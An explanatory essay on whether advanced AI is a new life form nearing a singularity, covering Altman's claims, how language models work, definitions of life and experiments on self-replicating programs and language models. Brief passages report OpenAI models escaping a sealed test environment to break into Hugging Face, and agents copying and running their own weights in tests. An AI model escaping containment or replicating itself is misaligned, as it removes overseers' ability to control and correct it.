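# Judging whether advanced AI is a new life form approaching a technological singularity

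## What the claim says and where it comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point beyond which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) is too fast for people to predict or control. Mathematicians and science fiction writers have discussed it since the 1950s, mostly as something far off. In 2026, several heads of AI companies began to say it had arrived. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said on a podcast released on July 25, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the point at which the technology can improve itself. On a second podcast, released on December 6, Altman put the event slightly in the future, saying humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026).

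This idea often appears alongside another, that advanced AI is a new form of life. Altman's two statements do not depend on the second idea, which has a different history.

### What would make Altman's statements true

In June 2025, Altman had already written in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Over eighteen months, his statements placed the singularity first in the past, then in the present, then in the near future. Even in the December conversation, he asked how people are supposed to "live through the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). At least one of these remarks would have to be wrong if the word named one event with a date, but as Sanders points out, nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold for it.

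The 2025 essay sets a low standard for the singularity. It "happens bit by bit" as wonders become routine, and AI tools that help researchers build better AI already count as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building better successors, which then do the same. By this standard, the July statement became true as soon as AI noticeably sped up AI research, but it is hard to say what would make it false. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) similarly notes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that, on Altman's gradual version, one could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

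In December Altman used a stricter standard. He described "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as a button that nobody has yet pressed, and wanted AI companies to agree on limits before anyone does. That fits what Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August, that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The July and December statements are compatible if the first refers to the start of a loop and the second to its completion. That reading is charitable, though, and "on the eve" is also a forecast.

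Andreas Dengel of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence thinks the singularity is far away. Dengel adds that Altman is a businessman whose statements shape expectations and attract investment. That is a good reason not to rely on Altman's word, but it isn't evidence of how near the singularity is, which depends on how the systems work and what people do with them.

### How a language model works

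Most current AI systems are built on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a very long calculation. The computer takes numbers that represent text, multiplies and adds them using billions of other numbers called weights, and produces a prediction.

The weights start out random, and training sets them. The training program takes a passage from a huge store of text, hides what comes next, and has the network assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 2%. The program works out which small change to each weight would have raised that probability, and makes all the changes at once. Then it moves to the next passage, repeating this through trillions of pieces of text. Afterwards, developers train the model further on examples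 of good answers and on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as programming. This all takes a lot of compute, the processing power that companies use to train models, run them and test research ideas.

When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a file. To use the model, a computer reads the file, calculates the probabilities for the next word, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. This process doesn't change the file. Developers ordinarily leave the training step that changes weights switched off while people use the model, partly because the same weights serve millions of users, so a change picked up in one conversation would reach everybody untested. A chatbot can seem to remember what a user said ten minutes ago because the software feeds the earlier text back in each time.

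An agent is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The software passes the model's output to a tool such as a web browser, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. In July 2026, days before Altman's first statement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) points out that the attack left the models unchanged, so they learned nothing from it.

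The same article concludes that today's AI cannot make itself smarter, because a smarter model takes a new training run, with new data selected by people, tens of thousands of specialist chips and enormous amounts of energy. This is true of a single model in use, but it is a weaker argument against recursive self-improvement than it seems, because that idea is about models helping to build better successors. A model with fixed weights can still write the code that trains the next model. The article accepts that models already help by generating training data and writing code, but replies that people still start every round. The dispute is therefore about how much of the work people still do, and the fact that a model's weights are fixed doesn't settle it.

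### Machines as living things

The idea of machine life is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in New Zealand, according to the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which called the lever, the wedge and the pulley the "earliest primordial types of mechanical life" and traced the descent of later machines from them. Butler thought that machines might eventually replace humans as the dominant species.

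An obvious objection is that machines do not have offspring, since people build them. Butler answered it in the novel *Erewhon* (1872) by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Perhaps people play the bee's role for machines. The reply is clever, but the bee only carries pollen, while people also design the machines.

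In the late 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann replaced the analogy with a design for a machine that could build a copy of itself. He kept the machine separate from a coded description of it. One part of the machine builds whatever a description specifies, and another copies descriptions without interpreting them. A controller runs both parts and puts the copied description into the new machine. Given a description of itself, this assembly produces a second one that can do the same. A copying error in the description passes to the offspring, so such machines could evolve as well as reproduce. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to build proteins and copying it for the next generation.

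Von Neumann worked out the design as a pattern on an abstract grid, not tied to any material, which made it possible to ask whether software could reproduce. In 1987 the American computer scientist Christopher Langton organised the first workshop on "artificial life" and proposed that biology should study "life as it could be" alongside life as we know it. On this view, what makes something alive is how it is organised, whatever it is made of, so a process inside a computer could be alive rather than a model of something alive. Not everyone accepts this view, and whether it is right depends on how one defines life.

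Nothing in this line of thought requires a machine to be clever. Von Neumann's self-copier could be as dim as a bacterium.

### The singularity

The idea of a technological singularity also goes back to von Neumann. In 1958, a year after his death, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technological progress. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam did not mention thinking machines in his account of the conversation.

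I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, supplied them. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
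4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further premise about how large each improvement is and how long it takes. If the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and each later improvement is half the previous percentage, every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good may still have been right about the explosion, but by writing "unquestionably" he assumed the missing premise. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he qualified his enthusiasm, calling it the last invention people need ever make only if it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

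Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used Ulam's word "singularity" for what Good's machine would bring about. In a 1993 essay, he argued that entities more intelligent than humans would drive progress ever faster and create still more intelligent entities. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes Vinge's description of the result as "the point where our models must be discarded". Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

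The futurist Ray Kurzweil made the term widely known with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which forecast human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He also predicted that people would merge with their machines. He reached the dates by extending exponential trends in computing, so his singularity results from steady exponential growth, whereas Vinge's begins when a machine smarter than people starts to improve itself. Kahn notes that both writers also expected AI to become self-aware and perhaps conscious. This expectation brings the idea of a singularity closest to the idea of AI as a life form, although something can be alive without being conscious, as an oak tree is.

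### Three meanings of one word

This history has left "singularity" with three meanings, and people slide between them.

In Good's sense, a singularity is an intelligence explosion, or recursive self-improvement in which each round of improvement speeds up the next. Finding out whether one is under way would require measuring whether improvements in AI are speeding up AI research.

Ulam and Vinge meant a limit to prediction, which concerns people as much as machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar idea in *Import AI 477* (2026). He told the International Monetary Fund in October that the world was in "the early stages of the singularity", meaning, as Kahn describes it, that AI speeds up science to a pace people will struggle to follow. There is some evidence for this. In the December interview, which 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026) translated into Chinese,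 Altman remarked that one could hardly find an expert who had foreseen in January what AI would do in mathematics by the end of the year. Yaniv Romano, a computer scientist quoted in the Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026), warns that models produce complex results in seconds which people may need months or years to verify. Still, experts have failed to foresee many things that were not singularities. One surprising year in one field is far from a general breakdown of prediction, and fast but steady progress could produce such a year without any explosion.

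The third meaning is the mathematical one that gave the singularity its name. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the word refers to a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date, however steep it looks. Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a personal blog post, contrasts it with a hyperbola, in which a fixed number is divided by the time left until some date, so the value goes to infinity as the date approaches. For example, suppose the speed of computers doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on. The waiting times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings. No physical quantity can do that, so a curve of this kind can at most describe growth until some limit stops it.

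Altman's 2025 essay describes exponential progress along "one smooth curve", which isn't a singularity by the third meaning. His December remarks fit the first two meanings better, since he worried about full recursive self-improvement and wanted a cap on how far AI outstrips people so that they can still "make good predictions about the future". Others use the word more loosely. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, 2026. As evidence, Stripe told Kahn about a boom in new businesses, including a 50% rise in sign-ups over the year before. That may well show that AI makes it easier to start a company, but it doesn't show that AI is building better AI.

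### Four questions

The claim that AI is a new life form approaching a singularity is therefore several claims, and one can accept some of them and reject others.

1. **Is AI alive?** This depends on a definition of life and on what AI systems do when they copy themselves or keep themselves running.
2. **Does AI improve AI?** This asks how much of the work of building better systems AI now does, and how much people still do.
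3. **Does that improvement accelerate?** AI could do most of the research and still run into problems that get harder faster than the researchers get better.
4. **Does the present differ from earlier booms?** AI has gone through several, and some ended in an AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest after promises were not met.

The third question arises only if the answer to the second is yes. The fourth is partly about money and expectations, and investors could lose a fortune even if the technology keeps improving.

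The first question, whether AI is alive, can be answered without settling the others. In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks. The bacteria are alive by anyone's definition, and they have evolved during the experiment. After 50,000 generations they grew roughly 70% faster than their ancestor in direct competition, though the gains came more and more slowly. If an AI system turned out to be alive in the same sense, copying itself, varying and adapting, that wouldn't show that it could design a better AI, since bacteria design nothing. It also wouldn't show that its improvement would speed up, since theirs slowed down, or whether investors had overpaid. Conversely, Good's argument requires a machine that is skilled at designing machines, but it doesn't require that machine to be alive.

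## Choosing a definition of life and applying it to AI

Biologists work without an agreed definition of life. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) lists 135 proposals, the earliest from 1855, and there may be thousands, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life*. The choice of definition hardly matters for a horse or a stone, but it matters a great deal for a language model, because the definitions disagree most about things unlike familiar animals and plants.

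### Five families of definition

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, sorts the proposals into five families.

In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how living things avoid decay. Hot soup cools and sandcastles slump when left alone, but a mouse maintains its structure for years. Under the *thermodynamic* definition, life is anything that maintains its order by consuming free energy (energy that can do work) from its surroundings. This is too broad because, as Cleland and Chyba (2002) note in *Defining 'Life'*, definitions based on order or energy have trouble excluding crystals and fire.

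The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti was stricter. His *chemoton*, first proposed in 1971, has three parts that depend on one another: a metabolism that turns food into the system's own materials, a membrane that holds everything together, and a template that carries information. A bacterium has all three, but a virus, which is a set of genes in a protein coat, has no metabolism and so does not meet his definition.

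The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things as *autopoietic*, or self-making. A living thing, in their view, is a network that produces its own components and boundary. A cell qualifies because its enzymes make the cell's parts, including the membrane and more enzymes. The definition doesn't require reproduction, so a sterile mule counts as alive.

The mule fails the *Darwinian* definition, at least on a literal reading. In the biochemist Gerald Joyce's wording, life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Walker writes in *Life doesn't have to be biological* that the definition came out of a NASA working group. Darwinian evolution requires reproduction, inherited variation, and differences in how successfully the variants reproduce. One can call a mule a "living entity" without calling it "life", but Cleland and Chyba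 ask for a better reason for that distinction than saving the definition.

The last family of definitions treats life as a *cluster* of properties, such as growth, metabolism, reproduction and response to surroundings. No single property is decisive, and something can be more or less alive. This approach works well for mules and viruses, but it doesn't draw the sharp line that people usually want from a definition.

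The word "chemical" in Joyce's definition would exclude all software, regardless of what it does. The astronomer Carl Sagan complained of "Earth chauvinism" in definitions that assume Earth's biochemistry. Hintze drops the word, as artificial-life researchers have done since Langton, and the verdicts below also leave it out. Readers who think life is a kind of chemistry can restore the word, in which case no program counts as alive.

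### A file, an agent or a lineage

The question "Is AI alive?" also leaves open what "AI" refers to. Biologists have the same trouble with viruses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consider the virus particle alive, some don't, and others consider it alive only inside an infected cell and merely a "seed" outside one. A stored weight file resembles the particle because it does nothing until a machine runs it. A running agent resembles the infection. "AI" could also refer to the whole lineage of models, together with the firms that train them and the machines that make and run them.

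| Definition | Stored weight file | Running agent | Lineage with its firms and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | No | Yes, like any computer that is switched on | Yes |
| Chemoton | No | No | No, except as a metaphor |
| Autopoietic | No | No, though Hintze thinks it comes close | Disputed |
| Darwinian, without "chemical" | No | Depends on how it reproduces | Disputed |
| Cluster or graded | Barely | Somewhat | More than the agent |

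The agent meets the thermodynamic criterion, but so does a running spreadsheet. Both use energy to maintain their order in a computer's working memory, which loses its contents almost at once when the power fails. Hintze adds that training turns electrical energy into the order of a trained model. That is right, but the energy is used during training, and afterwards the file keeps its order even on an unpowered disk.

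Hintze argues that language models come close to autopoiesis because they already write code and training data for language models. They also have a boundary of sorts, the file, though they don't build it themselves. But the code and data that a model writes help make its successor rather than itself, so the argument is stronger for the lineage than for the agent. The lineage does produce many of its own components, from chips to programs, but people still do much of this work. It's also hard to say where the lineage's boundary would run, for example, whether it would include the power company.

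The answer in the Darwinian row depends on how AI is copied. A computer copies a weight file exactly, and without variation there is no evolution. Evolution could occur if an agent trained a new model with errors that the new model inherited and passed on, a possibility that experiments can test.

Another requirement is that the system be self-sustaining, but a language model depends on machines and code that it didn't make. Hintze replies that every organism depends on things it doesn't make: people need amino acids from their food, and a virus uses a cell's entire machinery for reproduction. This shows that requiring total independence is too strict. The virus is a weaker example than Hintze suggests, though, because Hintze calls viruses clearly alive and many biologists would not.

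Developers train many AI variants, keep the ones that do well and reuse their designs and data in the next generation. This resembles Darwinian evolution, but the developers do the copying and choosing. Hintze mentions bus timetables, which planners often improve with programs that imitate natural selection. Nobody thinks the timetables are alive, because they can't reproduce. One could object that farmers choose which cows to breed and cows are still alive, but cows produce the calves themselves.

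The lineage includes thousands of employees, who eat, grow and have children, so it contains life on any definition. Any organization with human staff would pass for the same reason, so the lineage should be judged by whether the AI adds any sign of life that the machines in a car factory don't.

### What 68 researchers answered

Scientists' own definitions of life are less tidy than the five families suggest. For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) wrote to researchers who had published relevant work and asked each to define life in about three sentences, thinking as broadly as they wished, beyond life on Earth. They analysed 68 definitions from 14 countries, with 41 of the respondents in the United States.

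Three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) then scored every pair of definitions from −1, if they contradicted each other, to 1, if they agreed. Each model scored each pair six times, three times in each order. The researchers averaged the 18 scores for each pair and converted the average, *r*, into a distance, √(2(1 − *r*)), which is 0 for full agreement and 2 for full contradiction. A standard program started with each definition in its own group and repeatedly merged the two nearest groups, stopping when the next merger would have joined definitions that were far apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then named the groups and summarised what the definitions in each had in common.

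| Group | Definitions | Shared idea |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Autonomy | 24 | A self-maintaining system that processes information and pursues goals |
| Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems | 21 | A process that organises itself by using up a flow of energy |
| Self-Replicating Thermodynamic Systems | 8 | A physical system that sustains and reproduces itself |
| Self-Sustaining Dynamic Patterns | 4 | A pattern that keeps recreating the conditions for its own existence |
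| Pragmatic Definitional Skepticism | 4 | Definitions are tools for particular research purposes |
| Informational Self-Replication | 3 | Information that copies itself |
| Perceptual Categorization | 2 | "Alive" reflects how observers sort things |
| Dynamic Relational Process | 2 | Movement and exchange with others already alive |

Bender and colleagues see an emerging consensus because two overlapping groups contain 66% of the definitions. Their sample can't support that conclusion, since they picked the respondents by hand, as they acknowledge, and two of the definitions come from their own team. The groups are also less stable than the table suggests. Working alone, the three models produced between 7 and 11 groups, and they agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 53.7% of pairs. The supplement to the 2026 journal version includes Llama's grouping, which puts 32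 of the definitions into a single group.

More importantly for AI, two definitions in the same group can lead to opposite verdicts. Llama grouped František Baluška's "Living Cells and All Their Constructs" with the definition by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher and co-author of the study. Agüera y Arcas calls life a self-modifying "computational phase of matter" and adds that the matter may exist on a computer. Someone judging an AI by his definition would look at what the software does, rather than look for cells as Baluška's definition requires.

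The survey shows that reputable scientists disagree about what kind of thing life is. In 54% of the definitions, life is a matter of degree. The biologist Daniel McShea, for instance, wrote that earthworms are probably very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes only a little and rocks negligibly. Bender and colleagues suggest that current language models might sit between the groups for cognitive autonomy and informational self-replication, because they process information and pursue goals but can't maintain themselves physically. That is a reasonable guess about where the models resemble living things, but it doesn't settle whether they resemble them enough to count as alive.

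### Whether a microscope is life

Baluška's definition is broader than it seems. People consist of living cells and make microscopes, so on a literal reading a microscope is one of the cells' constructs.

The astrobiologist Sara Walker deliberately accepts a conclusion of this sort in *AI Is Life*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. She starts from the observation that complex objects don't appear by chance, but need a history of selection that builds up the information required to make them. A raven could not exist without its dinosaur ancestors and the evolution of feathers, and ChatGPT could not exist without apes that developed language. Walker thinks definitions of life have failed because they try to classify individuals, and so exclude parasites or include fire. In her view, life is a property of lineages, and includes everything that only a living lineage can produce. She therefore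 concludes that technology "is not artificially replacing life — it is life."

Walker herself raises the example of the microscope, which on this view is life, as are pencils and satellites. To avoid absurdity, she distinguishes "life" from "alive", which means actively carrying out evolution and selection. A dead cat is life, because only evolution produces cats, but it isn't alive, and the same is true of the microscope.

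This makes the view consistent but the title less exciting, since AI is life in the same sense that a pencil is. Whether AI is *alive* depends on whether it carries out evolution and selection, which is the Darwinian question again. Walker's view is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is a *new* form of life, because it treats AI as the continuation of a lineage about 3.8 billion years old.

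The broad definition suits Walker's field. An astronaut who found a microscope on Mars could be certain that there was life somewhere in its history, without having to find bacteria first. The definition is less useful for judging AI, because we already know that living things made it.

Walker also makes a bolder suggestion, that AI belongs to a major evolutionary transition like the one from single cells to animals. The living thing would be a planet-wide system of people and machines, with AI doing something like the work of a brain. Critics of the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that the Earth regulates itself like an organism, objected that the Earth can't evolve by natural selection. The same objection applies to Walker's suggestion, because natural selection needs a population of competing, reproducing things, and we know of only one such planet. The transition may still describe what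 is happening well, but it would need a test other than natural selection.

### Making oneself

At the other extreme, Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, holds that only things that make themselves can be agents, meaning things that act on their own behalf. A cell makes itself through three processes that keep one another going. Metabolism makes the raw proteins and fats. The cell's inner environment lets them fold and assemble into working parts. Some of those parts form the membrane, which maintains that environment by controlling what enters and leaves. If one process stops, the others soon stop too.

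A system like this has a goal of its own, which is to keep going, and in Jaeger's words "nobody told it to do so." A bacterium that swims towards food is acting for itself, whereas an algorithm acts for the people who wrote it, supplied its data and set its target. Jaeger adds that engineers deliberately separate software from hardware so that any program can run on any machine, while a cell's genes specify the enzymes that read them. On this view, it's a mistake to call a language model in a loop an "agent".

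Hintze's point about dependence doesn't resolve this. A cell takes in food and heat from outside but uses them to build itself, whereas a language model uses electricity without building any of its own parts.

The claim about goals is weaker. Natural selection gave the bacterium its tendency to swim towards food, much as training gave a model its tendencies, and neither the bacterium nor the model chose them. Models also sometimes do things that people don't want. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 did something the people running the test had tried to prevent, so it is hard to say that they did it on somebody's behalf.

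However, a bacterium falls apart if it stops working to stay alive, while an AI agent's existence doesn't depend on what it does, unless people decide to delete it. If the agent stops working on its task, its weights stay exactly as they were.

Jaeger concedes that programs can imitate autopoietic, or self-producing, systems, and that researchers since von Neumann have written some. But Jaeger argues that any such imitation must be incomplete, partly on mathematical grounds and partly because it runs in a world of symbols that its hardware keeps separate from physics. Those who share Langton's view of life would disagree. No experiment has settled the dispute, but we don't need to settle it to judge present systems, because nobody has built a language model that produces and maintains its own parts as an autopoietic system does.

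Jaeger also concludes that algorithms won't surpass people in general intelligence, arguing that agency requires autopoiesis and that general intelligence requires agency. The second claim is doubtful. If it were true, one could set a limit on what AI can do by studying how cells work, without testing any AI.

### Life without intelligence

De Collibus rejects that link between life and intelligence in *Are Large Language Models "alive"?*. A mosquito bumping against a window is alive but not very clever. Living things evolved intelligence to help them stay alive, and nobody has shown that intelligence can give rise to life. So a model's ability to write fluent Japanese is no evidence that it is alive. This is the most useful argument in the debate, because fluency is what makes people suspect that a model is alive, and it is almost irrelevant under the five definitions above.

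De Collibus also argues that people can switch a language model off and on again without its being "alive" or "dead". This argument is weaker, because Lenski's laboratory freezes samples of its bacteria and revives them years later, and they are no less alive for the interruption. De Collibus may mean that the model loses nothing when it stops. That is true and close to Jaeger's point, but then the argument depends on the model's lack of self-maintenance, and the switch is irrelevant.

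The paper's final argument is about complexity. Researchers in the OpenWorm project were still struggling to simulate *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. De Collibus infers that it makes no sense to ask whether an AI system is alive until artificial life is as complex as natural life. Hintze accepts the separation of life from intelligence but rejects this inference. The Darwinian definition doesn't require complexity. Digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, meet it even though they are far simpler than any worm.

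Hintze is right about that. A particular worm is hard to simulate because it has a great many parts to get right, but something new and simple could be alive without resembling a worm. Whether digital organisms are alive depends on whether we accept the Darwinian definition without the word "chemical", so De Collibus can still reject the example. But that rejection would rest on a choice of definition, and progress in simulating the worm would be irrelevant to it.

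### Measures of life-likeness

Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025), in *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, try to replace the argument with measurements. They combine older definitions of life, including NASA's, with signs such as self-maintenance and self-recognition, and propose tests for these.

One test imitates an immune system. The researchers corrupted some of the training data for a network that reads handwritten digits, and gave the network a filter that rejects examples according to its confidence in them. The filter caught all the corrupted data, but the network performed worse when the filter was too aggressive. Another test adapts the mirror test, in which a chimpanzee seems to recognise itself if it notices a mark on its forehead in a mirror. Partly trained image networks distinguished their own internal features from those of other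 networks with complete accuracy. The researchers also asked five chatbots to pick out their own answers from those of the others, and report that the chatbots could.

These results show that programs can detect bad data and match an output to its source. Spam filters also detect bad data, and people don't consider them alive. In the immune test, the researchers built the defence into the network, so its success shows that the filter works but is little evidence that the network tends to preserve itself. A chatbot may recognise its own answers by their style, as a teacher recognises a pupil's essay, without having any idea of itself.

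The tests would also misjudge organisms such as an oak, which would fail both versions of the mirror test. Self-recognition is therefore a poor measure of whether something is alive, whatever it may reveal about self-awareness. Alavi and colleagues say that they aren't claiming AI systems are conscious, and that recognising features doesn't confirm inner experience. The word "life-like" should be used with the same caution.

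*It is time to talk about inorganic life* describes a different measure, in which ChatGPT checks certain AI architectures against 132 definitions of life. Counting how many definitions a system satisfies gives extra weight to whichever idea people have restated most often.

### Whether any definition can settle the matter

Cleland and Chyba think it is premature to define life. Before chemists knew about molecules, people could define water only by its observable features, such as being wet, odourless and good for thirst. They had no way to tell which features were essential, and any definition might have covered another liquid that merely resembled water. Molecular theory settled the question by showing that water is H₂O. According to Cleland and Chyba, biology has no comparable theory of life, so a definition now can only list features of the life we know. They add that there may never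 be such a theory. If there is no natural boundary between life and non-life, where people draw one will always be a choice about how to use the word "life".

They also give an example of how scientists can adopt a definition without noticing. In 1976 NASA's two Viking landers tested the soil of Mars for microbes. The head of the biology team said that one experiment's result, on its own, would almost certainly have counted as evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists concluded that there was no life. Nobody had designed that instrument to detect life, but by relying on it, scientists in effect adopted a biochemical definition of life. It now appears that the instrument could have missed a million bacterial cells in a gram of soil.

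Machery is more sceptical still in *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life*. He argues that "life" is either an everyday concept or a scientific one. Psychology suggests that no definition will capture the everyday concept, because people don't sort things by checking lists of necessary and sufficient conditions. A scientific concept can be defined, but Machery thinks doing so is pointless. He notes that researchers keep mixing the two concepts. They propose a scientific definition, then reject a rival's because it classifies mules oddly, which is an appeal to everyday judgement.

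*Life's mechanism* (2020) responds to a related doubt, that even "dog" is hard to define. It argues that a sufficiently detailed definition of a dog can exclude a grey wolf. But people can check that definition because they already agree about which animals are dogs. That check isn't available for AI, because whether AI is alive is the disputed question that the definition is supposed to settle.

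Machery's dilemma is persuasive about the word "life", but "pointless" is too strong, because a judge can still see which verdicts stay the same when the definition changes. The weight file fails four of the five definitions and scores very low on the graded one, so anyone who says that a stored model is alive needs a reason that none of the five provides. The running agent fully meets only the thermodynamic definition, which a spreadsheet meets for the same reasons.

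Someone judging whether AI is alive can also choose a definition to suit a purpose. After decades of debate, doctors adopted whole-brain death as their working criterion for death because irreversibility mattered most for their decisions. No new fact about bodies forced the choice. People who ask whether AI is a new life form often want to know whether it could spread and adapt without anyone planning it, and for that purpose the Darwinian definition is the best of the five. It doesn't cover consciousness or moral worth, but applying it means finding out whether a model can produce offspring that inherit its variations and reproduce in turn. People can do that without agreeing on what to call the result.

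## Testing whether language models can reproduce and evolve

To apply the Darwinian definition to a language model, one has to check three conditions:

1. It reproduces, and its offspring reproduce in turn.
2. The offspring vary, and they pass their differences on.
3. Some variants leave more descendants than others because of those differences.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) take these conditions from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that evolution happens wherever all three are met.

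### Why a perfect copy cannot evolve

In tests, some AI agents have copied their own weights and started the copy running. This is reproduction but not evolution, because the copies are exact. Suppose a model makes a thousand copies of itself and people delete half of them. The surviving copies are identical to the deleted ones, so the model could become very common without later copies getting any better at avoiding deletion.

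Computer viruses have the same limitation. Ray (1991) wrote in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that they are capable of "self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". A computer virus gains a new ability when somebody writes the code for it.

### Programs that evolve

Ray, an ecologist, got programs to evolve by running them on a simulated computer that sometimes copied them incorrectly. His system, Tierra, flipped a bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that a program copied. Ray wrote a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and put it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. When the memory was nearly full, Tierra began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

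Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. In one case, a single flipped bit made a program calculate its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying instructions. They reproduced by running a neighbour's. Other programs then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some evolved to take over a parasite's processing time to copy themselves.

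Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a successor called Avida in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. In Avida, a program that performs a calculation gets extra processing time and so reproduces faster. Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations from a program that could copy itself but couldn't calculate. In 23 of them, programs evolved that could do the hardest rewarded task, comparing two 32-bit strings and marking every position where they match. When the researchers rewarded only that task, it evolved in none of 50 populations, because the complex ability had to build on simpler ones that were useful in their own right.

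Some biologists were unimpressed. "Computers can give you only what you put in," Francisco Ayala says in O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003). Ray did put in the starting conditions (the first program, the copying errors and the rule for deleting programs), but he didn't put in the parasites.

Both systems needed a programmer to write the first self-copying program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without a self-copying program. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program in a simple language in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer joined pairs of programs end to end, ran each combined program and split it again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner, but nothing rewarded it for doing so.

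To find out whether self-copying programs had taken over, the researchers compared how varied the bytes in the soup were with the soup's compressed size per byte. For random bytes, the two numbers are about equal. If copies of one program fill the soup, the bytes can still be varied, but the soup compresses to very little, so a gap opens between the numbers. This gap appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. It appeared about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation, so they concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

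*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, undermines that explanation. The researchers built a test that recognises a single self-copying program before it spreads. In the soup, the first one appeared after about 5 million programs on average. When they generated programs at random, with instructions making up half of the bytes, they found one after about 450,000. Random generation can therefore find a self-copying program faster than the soup does, given the right mix of bytes. Interaction matters afterwards, because a program must overwrite others to take over the soup.

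Whether self-copying programs arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none arise in billions of executions in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance. However, none arose even in a variant of the language where 25 bytes are enough.

### How a language model can reproduce with errors

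In *From Text to Life*, Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) suggested treating a language model as the combination of its training data and its code, and that this combination might one day replicate as Tierra's programs do. In 2026, Hintze built something close to this and compared five ways a language model could reproduce.

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy |
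|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights | None | A file copy |
| Reciting a genome that trains a new model | The genome, a text | Errors in reciting | Training a small model |
| Copying the weights with mutations | The weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy |
| Teaching | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in reciting | Days of training |
| Copying the weights, then fine-tuning the copy | The weights and a collection of texts | Changes to the texts | A short training run |

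A running model ordinarily can't read its own weights, so it can't copy itself from the inside. The genome gets around this in the way von Neumann proposed, with a description that serves both as building instructions and as something to copy. It is a text that is also a computer program, and the cycle runs as follows:

1. A program called "the box" runs the genome. The genome creates a small neural network with random weights and trains it on one text, the genome itself, until the network has memorised it.
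2. The box prompts the trained network with "Let there be life!", and the network recites the genome one character at a time.
3. The box runs the recited text as a new genome, which trains a new network.

The computer picks each character according to the network's probabilities, so it sometimes picks a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations. Every new network starts with random weights, so it inherits only the text.

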